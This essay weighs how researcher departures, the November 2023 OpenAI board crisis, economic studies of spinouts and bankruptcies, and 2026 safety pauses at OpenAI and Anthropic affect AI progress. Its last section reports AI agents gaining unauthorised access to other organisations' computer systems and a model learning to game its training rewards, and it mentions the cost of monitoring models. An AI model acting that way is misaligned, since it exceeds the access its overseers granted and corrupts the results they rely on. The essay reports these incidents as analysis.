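The losses were especially heavy among people working on the long-term dangers of AI. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. He thought they were giving up one by one as OpenAI became more focused on products. Losing safety staff does not obviously slow the development of more capable models, and might speed it up if fewer people object to a release.

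The essayist Gwern Branwen disagreed in *Is OpenAI OK?*, which he began after Sutskever left. Safety researchers had helped develop the training from human feedback that made chatbots useful, so he argued that a lab that drove them out would lose future discoveries too. He put more weight on taste, the ability to pick the right idea before anyone has proved it. In his view, OpenAI had beaten richer labs because a few people bet early on very large language models, and most of those people had left.

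Gwern expected OpenAI to keep growing for years by making its models bigger, since that no longer took much originality. He predicted that it would report better and better financial results while gradually losing its lead, and would then miss the next big idea. He thought OpenAI would either stay ahead of everyone or turn out to have been finished already, with few possibilities in between.

So far, something in between has happened. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in September 2024, was a big new idea. But according to Nvidia, Sutskever led research behind it, so it shows what OpenAI could do before he left. GPT-6 Astra is a better test because it came out more than two years after his departure. It took first place on Epoch AI's index in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes big gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. It also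 reports OpenAI's announcement, days later, that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Gwern was right that OpenAI would lose the clear lead it had with GPT-4. He was also right that its financial results would be good, since it was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The valuation doesn't help to decide whether OpenAI was in decline, because he expected good financial results either way.

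His prediction that OpenAI would miss the next big idea has not come true. OpenAI still had one of the top two models in November 2026, so no rival had found an approach that left it behind. But he set no date, so this part of the prediction is hard to disprove.

The departures may still have set OpenAI back a lot. Perhaps it would be six months ahead of Anthropic if Sutskever, Murati and Schulman had stayed, or if Anthropic's founders had never left. Google and Meta also spent heavily on catching up, so we can't tell how much of its lead OpenAI lost because people left. The frontier itself has kept rising at a steady pace since late 2024.

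Senior people continued to leave in 2026. Infobae cites a count of at least 14 who had left or reduced their roles by August, including three who announced their departures on the same day in April. Most of them ran areas such as sales, marketing, products and infrastructure, but the head of safety systems also left. GPT-6 Astra came out weeks later, too soon for these departures to have affected it much.

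### Leaving because of the danger

Some researchers leave because they don't want to help build technology they think could kill people. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and was working on pretraining when he resigned in September 2026. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for keeping superhuman AI under control (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

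If someone like Coxon stops doing frontier research altogether, rivals gain nothing, and only whoever fills the vacancy offsets the loss. But the direct loss is tiny. If a lab has 1,000 equally good researchers and never replaces one who leaves, its progress slows by 0.05% in the model where chips and people matter equally, so a year's progress takes about four hours longer. If a tenth of the researchers at every lab left the field and nobody replaced them, a year's progress would take about 20 days longer.

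These resignations could have a much larger effect by influencing the people who hear about them. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised to introduce a bill to pause AI development. If Congress passed such a law, no American lab could make up for the progress lost at another.

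## The attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, unlike Jacob Coxon, who resigned alone. The board gave in within days. For a while, Microsoft seemed likely to hire most of the leading lab's staff, and some people who worried about AI argued over whether that would slow AI down.

### From dismissal to return

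On Friday 17 November, four members of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI voted 4–0 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Much of the detail came out later, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The witnesses were recalling events from two and a half years earlier, and several had an interest in the outcome.

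GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 documents from the case, gives most of this sequence:

| November 2023 | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The board dismisses Altman. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigns, as do its head of research and a handful of other researchers |
| Saturday 18 | Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, prepares a new subsidiary that could employ them |
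| Sunday 19 | The board appoints a second interim chief executive. Microsoft offers to hire Altman and his colleagues |
| Monday 20 | Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sign a letter threatening to follow him |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announces that Altman will return, with a new board |

By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed the letter, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had a job for every OpenAI employee, according to the letter as quoted in 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*.

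The letter also claimed that the board had told executives that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, later confirmed the gist of this under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), he recalls executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalls that Helen Toner, another director, replied that it would be consistent, and he disagreed with her.

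OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, which is a different goal from preserving the company. But Toner's reply makes most sense if OpenAI's work would have ended with the company, or if more careful people would have taken it over. If the same people had continued the work elsewhere, destroying OpenAI would have had little benefit.

The board also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. The merger would probably have failed anyway, since most of OpenAI's staff were demanding Altman's return.

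### Wentworth's case for good news

*Dialogue on the Claim* (2023) records a two-hour exchange between John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, and another member of the online forum LessWrong. Both were writing after Microsoft's offer and expected Altman and many of his colleagues to take it.

Wentworth thought the firing had made a catastrophe less likely. He expected the people most eager to race to go to Microsoft, where bureaucracy would make them much less productive, and those who stayed at OpenAI to do more safety research and less work on making models more capable. He thought it would also be fine if OpenAI closed instead. In either case, he believed the lab that arguably led the race was now out of it, and that hardly anything else in corporate governance could have helped as much.

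The other participant expected Altman to avoid the bureaucracy. Microsoft would have to treat him well because he could take his followers elsewhere, and he would get more money with less effort than when he had to court investors. He would also have fewer restraints, because the people at OpenAI who took the dangers seriously, such as Sutskever and Jan Leike, would have less influence at a company that cared more about profit.

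Much of the disagreement was about what happens to small companies inside large ones. Wentworth pointed to LinkedIn, which he thought had been at its best just before Microsoft bought it. The person he was debating agreed about LinkedIn but mentioned Pixar, which kept a lot of freedom after Disney bought it. In the comments, an employee of GitHub, which Microsoft had also bought, said GitHub still had its own tools and much of its own culture, though less than at first. Someone else said Altman must have known about Microsoft's bureaucracy and had still chosen to go there rather than start a company.

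The interlocutor also feared that Google would feel more threatened by a Microsoft with its own frontier lab, and would race harder. Wentworth replied that it didn't matter how hard a company raced if it was too far behind to win. He thought Facebook was already that far behind, and expected Microsoft to be within a year. One commenter objected that Facebook was only a year or two behind, so the leading labs could not slow down for longer than that without being overtaken.

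The interlocutor also worried that people would trust safety researchers less. If those researchers discovered something important about how to train AI safely, but it was expensive to use, OpenAI's former staff might ignore it because it came from the same circle as the people who had tried to fire Altman without explaining why. Officials might avoid that circle too. Wentworth agreed that this could happen but thought people in the circle exaggerated the problem because their own reputation was at stake. He asked how much more likely the loss of trust made a disaster, and the interlocutor didn't feel able to give a number.

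By the end, both agreed that their disagreement depended largely on how productive OpenAI's former staff would be at Microsoft. The interlocutor predicted that Microsoft would release new GPT models at least as fast as OpenAI had.

In a poll in the comments, 31 people disagreed with Wentworth's claim and only three others agreed. Two of those three changed their minds once Altman looked likely to return. The poll is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress because the question was about overall danger, and readers who expected a slowdown could still have disagreed with Wentworth because of the loss of trust.

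Thirty-six hours after the exchange, Wentworth added a note: "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly." His forecast that Altman and his followers would end up at Microsoft had turned out wrong, so his prediction about what Microsoft would do to them was not tested.

### What the move might have cost

The number of signatures is a problem for one part of Wentworth's argument. He expected the people keenest on racing to leave and the more cautious ones to stay, but 97% of the staff signed. If they had all left, OpenAI would have had 23 people, too few to keep a frontier lab going, whatever they wanted to work on.

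A team that moves together to a large company also loses much less than researchers who leave in ones and twos, because its members still work with each other. In this case they would have joined Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's supercomputers and held a licence to use its technology. According to GeekWire, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the company could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. The team would therefore have depended largely on the machines it was already using. OpenAI might have kept its contract for those machines, but with 23 people it would have had little use for them.

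Microsoft was also prepared to pay for the whole team, which it estimated would cost about $25 billion, mostly to match the pay and shares that staff would be giving up. That is about $32 million per employee, and nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. After spending that much, Microsoft would have had good reason to protect the team from its own bureaucracy, though it might also have wanted products quickly.

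The crux can be put into a simple formula. Suppose the team loses *d* months to the move and then works at a fraction *p* of its old productivity. Over *T* months, the work lost is:

**months of work lost = d + (1 − p) × (T − d)**

The table covers two years, with an assumed three-month disruption. The offset share is the part of OpenAI's work that would have continued at Microsoft. It excludes how other labs would have reacted.

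| Productivity at Microsoft, compared with OpenAI | Work lost over two years | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months | 88% |
| 75% | 8 months | 66% |
| 50% | 13.5 months | 44% |
| 25% | 19 months | 22% |

The team would have had to work 14% faster at Microsoft than at OpenAI to lose nothing. So the move would probably have slowed OpenAI's own line of work, even if the interlocutor was mostly right. The slowdown would have been as large as Wentworth hoped only if Microsoft had ruined the team.

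Even if OpenAI had stopped completely in November 2023, the best model on the market would probably have been the same for the next six months. GPT-4 was already out, and OpenAI's next big release, GPT-4o, did not come until May 2024.

The bigger loss might have been a delay to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which it released in September 2024. One commenter on the dialogue expected Microsoft to focus on adding existing models to its software and spend less on speculative research. If Microsoft had done that, o1 could have come much later, and so could the rival models that followed it. But a three-month disruption alone would have made little difference.

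Without Microsoft's offer, the staff might have scattered. Courthouse News reports that Nadella wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or going to Google or xAI. A scattered team would have got less done, but several rivals would have learned OpenAI's unpublished methods at once. Those methods were especially valuable in 2023 because nobody had yet matched GPT-4. Another commenter expected a break-up to speed up AI for this reason. Scattering would probably have slowed the frontier at first, then helped the followers catch up.

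### Why the threat worked

Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given him many of his examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty, but she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the board for a fuller explanation. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever changed his mind, which he called "a Hail Mary", and voted to bring Altman back because he shared that fear.

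Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board and made the staff's threat to leave much more believable (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella denied ever demanding Altman's return. The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* reports that Tasha McCauley, another director, remembered him wanting everything put back as it was. Whether or not Nadella demanded Altman's return, the offer strengthened the staff's position.

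It did so in two ways, which an example with invented numbers can separate. Suppose the board values keeping the staff without Altman at 10 points, and Altman's return at 4. If it holds out and the staff leave, it gets some lower value, *L*. The board should hold out only if it thinks the chance of a walkout is below:

**(10 − 4) ÷ (10 − L)**

If the staff would scatter and much of their work would stop, a board that feared the work might set *L* at 3. It should then give in only if the chance of a walkout is above 86%. If the staff would all carry on at Microsoft, beyond the board's control, *L* might be 0, and the board should give in if the chance is above 60%. Microsoft's offer made a walkout both more likely and worse for the board. The directors believed the threat, so the staff never had to carry it out.

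The same thing could happen to a board that ordered a lab to slow down, though OpenAI's board had not ordered any research to slow or stop. Toner said it acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever's memo to the other directors also complained that Altman had created a poor environment for developing AGI safely. Staff might react differently to a pause, especially if a chief executive they trusted explained it and their shares kept their value.

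The threat also depended on a company that could afford to hire everyone and had enough chips for their work. Such a company would be harder to find now, because at OpenAI's current valuation, matching its employees' unvested shares would probably cost far more than $25 billion. A smaller group with rare skills could still make a credible threat, because rivals with less money than Microsoft could afford to hire it.

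We can't tell from the signatures how many people would have left. Signing became safer as more colleagues did it, and staff who only wanted Altman back had good reason to sound determined. Apart from the few who resigned on the Friday, nobody had to choose between OpenAI and Microsoft. The episode is therefore good evidence about the bargaining power of a united staff, but almost no evidence about how fast they would have worked in their new jobs.

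The failed attempt made another one by the board less likely. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Nadella, who had vetted candidates for the new board, testified that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he didn't think safety was the challenge.

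## Evidence from other industries and from science

OpenAI's staff never moved to Microsoft, so nobody learned how much work they would have lost by moving. Economists have measured similar losses in other industries and in universities, where companies fail and leading scientists die often enough to provide hundreds of cases. They mostly count patents and scientific articles, and judge the quality of each by how often later work cites it. AI labs keep many of their best methods secret, so patents would be a poor guide to their progress. But in the older fields, economists can compare people who lost an employer or a colleague with similar people who didn't.

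### Spinouts in chips and disk drives

The standard example of departing staff starting rival companies comes from the early chip industry. In 1957, eight researchers fell out with William Shockley, the head of Shockley Semiconductor in California, and left to start Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild became a leading chip company, then lost staff in the same way. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, two of the original eight, founded Intel in 1968, and another group from Fairchild founded AMD a year later. So many companies came out of Fairchild that people called them the "Fairchildren". Andrew Grove, who went from Fairchild to Intel and later ran it, made a point of discouraging Intel's employees from leaving for start-ups.

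If Fairchild were typical, losing people would hurt a leading company but speed up its industry, and the offset share would be above one. But nobody knows what Noyce and Moore would have built if they had stayed, and the story leaves out the spinouts that failed.

Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, studied the whole disk-drive industry from 1977 to 1997, including the companies that failed. The more capable a company was when employees left to start their own, the more capable the new company was and the longer it tended to last. Franco and Filson (2000), in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, explain this with a model in which employees learn their employer's methods and then use them in companies of their own. Employees in effect pay for this training, so the employer gets something in return for the knowledge it will lose.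 The model's predictions about which companies form and survive fit the disk-drive data.

Spinouts from a leading AI lab should therefore do better than most start-ups, as long as their founders' knowledge is up to date. A lab that had been paused for two years would probably produce weaker spinouts, because its staff would know less about current methods.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that companies strong in both technology and opening up new markets produced fewer spinouts than companies strong in only one. Perhaps a company with both strengths can use its employees' ideas itself. A lab that slows down can use fewer of those ideas, so more of its staff may want to leave.

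Disagreement is another common reason to leave. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) reviewed evidence from several industries and found that disputes over strategy often played a central part. Economists find this awkward to model, because perfectly rational people who share all their evidence should agree. In practice, managers can look at the same technology for months and still disagree about its value.

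Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that many spinouts have carried on with an old idea their employer was abandoning. Most models assume instead that people leave to pursue a new idea their employer has turned down. In Thompson and Chen's model, a management team considers switching to another technology whose value is uncertain, and managers who disagree strongly enough with the decision leave and form their own company.

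This is close to what might happen at a lab that halted work on more powerful models. Staff who thought the halt was a mistake would be the most likely to leave, and they would want to continue the work it had stopped. A chosen pause has a low offset share only while the lab keeps its staff, so the share could rise if the pause lasted long enough for the disagreement to harden. Those who stayed would be more cautious on average. Unlike Thompson and Chen's managers, though, most of those who left would find it easier to join a rival than to start a company.

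### Employers in financial trouble

Babina (2019), in *Destructive Creation at Work*, used US Census records to study what employees do when their company runs short of money. She looked at industries in sudden downturns, where sales had fallen over two years and share prices had dropped by more than 30%. Within each industry, she compared companies that had entered the downturn with a lot of debt to companies that had little.

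In normal times, about 1.5% of a public company's employees joined the founding team of a new company within three years. In a downturn, the rate was about a fifth higher, or roughly 1.8%, at a company with unusually high debt (one standard deviation more). The extra departures peaked in the third year and had stopped by the fourth. Well-paid employees accounted for most of them, and the companies they joined grew faster than typical start-ups.

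Babina calculates that the struggling companies lost 11.3 jobs per 100, while the new companies created 3.8, making up for about a third of the loss. The true share is probably higher, because the struggling companies shrank mainly by hiring fewer people, and some of the people they didn't hire must have found work elsewhere. On the other hand, a job at a new company doesn't necessarily involve research.

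Babina found no significant increase in moves to established companies, but this is the result least likely to carry over to AI. She attributes it to the risk that an established company would steal a new hire's idea. AI labs compete for skilled researchers whether or not they bring an idea, and several of OpenAI's best-known former employees went straight to a rival. Her data also leave out California. The effect she measured came from states that are less willing to enforce non-compete agreements, so departures from Californian labs could well be more common.

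### Breaking up a team

Bankruptcy is closer to a lab's collapse. In *Teams and Bankruptcy* (2024), Baghai, Silva and Ye followed inventors at about 950 American companies that went bankrupt between 1980 and 2015. They compared these inventors with others whose employers went bankrupt in a different year, so that everyone in the study had worked for a company that eventually failed.

Inventors who kept working filed about 4% fewer patents in the ten years after their employer went bankrupt than in the ten years before. The decline reached 6% in the third year and then faded. It was concentrated among inventors who depended on their colleagues. Those who had shared every patent with a colleague at the bankrupt company had a 6% larger fall in patents and a 10% larger fall in citations per patent than those who had worked alone.

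Teams broke up mainly in the year of the bankruptcy and the year after. In those two years, inventors were a third less likely than before to have kept at least three-quarters of their recent co-authors. New teams formed within about two years, but inventors who relied on teamwork remained less productive for several more years. The new teams were apparently not as good as the old ones, at least at first.

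Keeping colleagues together reduced the loss of output. Inventors who had produced valuable work together were more likely to move to the same new employer. Inventors whose company was bought by another industrial company did better than those whose company closed. Where courts enforced non-compete agreements, colleagues were less likely to end up together and their output fell further. Baghai and colleagues contrast these losses with earlier findings that inventors who had lost a collaborator to death still had 15% lower output eight years later, perhaps because no employer can reunite that team.

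These figures suggest that OpenAI's team would have lost much less work by moving to Microsoft than John Wentworth expected. With the three-month disruption assumed earlier and a 4% to 10% drop in productivity, it would have lost four or five months of work over two years.

Bankrupt companies may be a misleading comparison, though. Their profits and assets were shrinking before they filed, so some inventors probably moved to employers with more money and better equipment, which would have offset part of the harm. Someone leaving a frontier lab is more likely to move to an employer with fewer chips.

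Teamwork has also become more important. Teams now produce 80% of American patents, up from 45% in 1976, according to *Ideas and Firm Dynamics* (Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang, 2026). Complex knowledge seems to be especially hard for one person to take to a rival. Ganco (*Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 2013) studied inventors in the American semiconductor industry and found that the more complex their work had been, the less of it reached rival companies when they changed jobs. For an AI lab, hiring ten people from ten different teams could therefore be worth much less than hiring one team of ten.

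### Going public

Companies can also lose inventors when they are doing well. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Shai Bernstein (2011) compared companies that sold shares to the public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Because the two groups might have differed anyway, he used movements in the Nasdaq share index soon after filing to isolate the effect of going public. A fall in the index made a company more likely to withdraw, but a few bad weeks on the stock market shouldn't affect the quality of its research years later.

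Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reports that the average quality of companies' patents, measured by citations, fell by about 40% in the five years after the companies went public. Companies that stayed private showed no such decline. An earlier draft of the study put the relative decline at 50%. Skilled inventors left the newly listed companies, and those who stayed became less productive.

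Listed companies made up for part of this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' inventions. Those purchases by themselves add nothing to the industry's total, because the inventions already existed. The inventors who left may also have done good work elsewhere, so a 40% fall inside the company could be a much smaller loss overall. Bernstein warns in *IPOs and Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) against concluding that listings are bad for innovation. The hope of selling shares one day may encourage people to start inventive companies.

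Anthropic went public too recently to show whether it will follow this pattern. It raises money partly to buy computing power, which could make its remaining researchers more productive even if some of their best colleagues leave. Few of the companies in Bernstein's sample, which filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, probably depended as heavily on expensive equipment.

In a general crash, rivals would be short of money too. *Crisis Innovation*, a study of the Great Depression by Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Mezzanotti, found that inventors in badly affected areas filed fewer patents, but that later work cited their patents as much as before. Some of these inventors moved into companies, where they eventually produced more influential work. Lost funding may therefore have stopped the less important projects first. It is doubtful that the same would happen at an AI lab, because the most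 ambitious training runs are also the most expensive.

### The loss of leading scientists

Gwern Branwen argued that a few people's judgement explains OpenAI's success. If that is true of a lab, losing those people should hold back their whole field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by comparing what happened in the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with what happened in similar specialities whose leading scientists were still alive.

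After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published much less in the field. But scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, according to an earlier version of the study, and unusually many of these extra articles became highly cited. Many of their authors were new to the field and drew on different earlier research. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star, and that leading scientists tend to keep control of a field for too long.

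The 8.6% is the increase in outsiders' articles, not the share of the lost output that they replaced. Suppose that a star and their collaborators had written 20 of a field's 100 articles a year, and outsiders the other 80. An 8.6% increase would add about seven articles a year. That would make up for the loss only if the star's group's output had fallen by no more than about a third, though the new articles might be more important than the old ones.

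AI's leading researchers have less power to keep others out, because they don't decide who gets public grants and rival labs have their own money and ideas about what to build. But within a lab, a senior researcher can decide which projects get chips. If that person leaves, colleagues may get to try something the leader had dismissed, and the lab's direct loss could be smaller than it looks. Leaving also differs from dying because a researcher who leaves OpenAI can keep working and can compete with it.

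Scientists who leave one country can increase invention in another. After a 1933 law, universities in Nazi Germany dismissed Jewish academics, many of whom fled to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared American patents in the fields of émigré chemists with American patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields and remained high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). The increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, not from greater productivity among established American inventors.

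The 31% measures only what the United States gained. Fabian Waldinger studied Germany's losses by comparing university departments that lost scientists in the dismissals with departments that lost buildings to wartime bombing. The bombed departments eventually recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later. So some of what American chemistry gained from the émigrés was lost to German science, but the loss can't simply be subtracted from the gain, because the gain is measured in patents and the loss in academic work.

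The gain from a move between AI labs would probably be smaller. The chemists moved to a country where fewer people had their knowledge, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same city and already use similar methods. AI also has plenty of newcomers, and a famous researcher who starts a new lab may mainly attract people from other labs rather than bring new people into the field.

### When Bell had to share its patents

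In the examples so far, knowledge spread through people. It can also spread when a government forces a company to share it. In 1956, the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network and owned the laboratory that had invented the transistor, settled a government antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents royalty-free.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. A 2017 version of the study found a 17% increase in inventions that built on Bell's patents, most of it from young and small companies. The increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications.

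Newcomers to telecommunications could now use the patents for free, but they probably had few customers because Bell still controlled the telephone network and made its own equipment. Newcomers to other markets faced no similar barrier.

The Bell case helps in judging what would happen if a slowed lab published its methods or released its models openly. Companies that apply AI to medicine or design software could probably make good use of them. At the frontier, established rivals would benefit most, because they already have the chips and customers that newcomers lack. But the case doesn't show what happens when a leader slows down, because Bell went on doing research after 1956. Others gained access to its old inventions without losing the benefit of its next ones.

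### Lost, moved or gained

The results can be sorted by where the work went. The table gives a rough offset share where the published numbers allow one.

| Event | Work lost | Work that moved or grew elsewhere | Rough offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer goes bankrupt (Baghai and colleagues) | Some inventors stop; the rest file 4% fewer patents | Most inventors continue, at their old company or a new one | 64% to 96% of patents |
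| Indebted employer hits hard times (Babina) | 11.3 jobs per 100 | 3.8 jobs at new companies | 33% of jobs, probably more |
| Company goes public (Bernstein) | About 40% of patent quality at the company | Leavers work elsewhere | Unknown |
| Leading scientist dies (Azoulay and colleagues) | Much of the collaborators' output | Outsiders publish 8.6% more | Unknown, possibly above 100% |
| Chemists flee Germany (Moser and colleagues) | Research in Germany | 31% more American patents in their fields | Unknown |

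The range for bankruptcies is wide because some inventors never patented again. Baghai and colleagues' figures imply that about two-thirds of inventors were still filing patents two years later. About 64% of the original output survived (two-thirds of 96%) if everyone who stopped did so because of the bankruptcy, and 96% if they would all have stopped anyway. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. Some of the surviving work stayed at the same company, because some bankrupt companies recovered and kept their inventors.

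Of these results, only those where a leading scientist's death made room for outsiders suggest that a field does better when it loses people or a company. Even there, the gain in quality is clearer than the gain in quantity. Fairchild remains the best example of a loss that sped up an industry, but it is a single case with nothing to compare it to.

All of these studies measure average output over several years, which tracks total research effort more closely than the capability frontier. A 6% drop in an inventor's patents for three years is a small setback. But the lead in AI changes about every seven weeks, so a team that took only six months to settle in at a new employer could lose its next discovery to someone else, even if it later recovered fully.

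### The cost of starting again

A frontier AI lab needs far more capital than a chip or disk-drive start-up did. Intel began in 1968 with about $2.5 million, or roughly $25 million in today's money. Anthropic spent more than that per day, on average, on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

Babina found that employees of struggling companies left to join start-ups more often in high-tech and service industries, where a company's value lies largely in its people. She found no effect in manufacturing, which needs costly machinery. She gives the example of General Motors, whose employees are unlikely to start a similar company when it runs short of cash.

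Researchers at a frontier lab can leave with valuable ideas, but testing them at full scale takes equipment that costs billions. Unlike a car maker, a new lab can rent its equipment, so the high cost makes new competitors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

In chips and disk drives, employees could take a good idea to a new company and soon compete with their old employer. Competing in AI takes more capital, so it would mostly be other established labs that made up for a slowdown at a leading lab. Spinouts could still make up for losses in areas that need less compute, such as cheaper training methods or tools for a particular industry.

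The bankruptcy results are a better guide to progress at the AI frontier than the Fairchild story, because many of the bankrupt firms' inventors continued their work at established companies. The results suggest that rivals could recover much of a failed lab's work if they hired its teams intact and had enough chips for them. They are much weaker evidence about a pause, in which the lab keeps its teams and chips.

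## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their research for safety reasons but kept their researchers and chips. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over a safety concern. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a direct test of how much a voluntary slowdown at a leading lab slows AI progress overall.

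Both labs paused work after their AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules. At that level, the rules committed OpenAI to pause development until it had better safeguards.

### The pauses

Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. Labs call each set of tasks, with its tools and scoring, an environment.

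| When | Lab | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, after the July incident | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Other research and training, and all customer products |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, and some hacking tests | RL in other environments |
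| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL and internal use of its most capable models | Service to customers |
| From late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra |

The details for August come from the labs' own accounts: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its follow-up *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For September, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the pause's length and end date.

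OpenAI never said when its first slowdown began, as TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) points out. The hold on the largest run was in place by 18 August, so it lasted at least ten days. If it began after the July incident, it lasted at most about six weeks.

Some reports made the August slowdown sound bigger than it was. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) called it an indefinite training halt, but the largest run restarted eight days after the article was published. OpenAI also said in its policy newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or customer products.

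However, the disruption went beyond the two-week halt. On 18 August, many research jobs involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

Anthropic had diverted more of its staff in the spring, before the incidents became public. In April it stopped making changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes these moves alongside the summer pauses, but Anthropic says most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by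 early summer.

### How much research the labs lost

Neither lab has published how much work it lost, though OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Treating the pauses as if they had stopped all research at the labs gives an upper limit on the loss.

OpenAI's two training halts lasted 25 days between them. OpenAI had 28% of the five labs' compute, so if compute stands in for research input, a complete stop for 25 days would have cost the five labs this share of a year's research:

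**(25 ÷ 365) × 28% = 1.9%**

If progress again rises with the square root of research input, a year's progress would take about three and a half days longer. The second row of the table shows a more exaggerated case, in which OpenAI did no research for the 11 days in September or for the six weeks that its largest run may have been on hold, and Anthropic stopped completely for four weeks.

| Assumed stop | Share of the five labs' yearly research lost | Extra time for a year's progress |
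|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for 25 days | 1.9% | 3.5 days |
| OpenAI for 53 days and Anthropic for 28 | 5.5% | 10.5 days |

The real loss must have been smaller than the one in the second row, since most work at both labs continued. So even if rivals made up for none of it, the pauses probably delayed AI progress by days rather than weeks on this measure.

Some of the time also went into work that improves models. During its April freeze, Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of its training environments, including tasks that didn't work and tasks that a model could cheat on. Training on broken tasks wastes compute, and a model that learns to cheat is less useful to customers. In February, Anthropic had thrown away three days of training on one model because the model had learned to game its rewards. Repairing environments should make such losses rarer, so a lab that pauses to do this may get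 back some of the time later.

The new safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the model runs it monitors. If half of a lab's research compute goes to runs that need monitoring, and the lab can't get more chips, the useful work in that half would fall from 50 units to about 42, leaving the lab with 92 of its original 100. Its progress would slow by about 4%, so each year's progress would take about 16 days longer, slightly more than the delay from one complete two-week stop.

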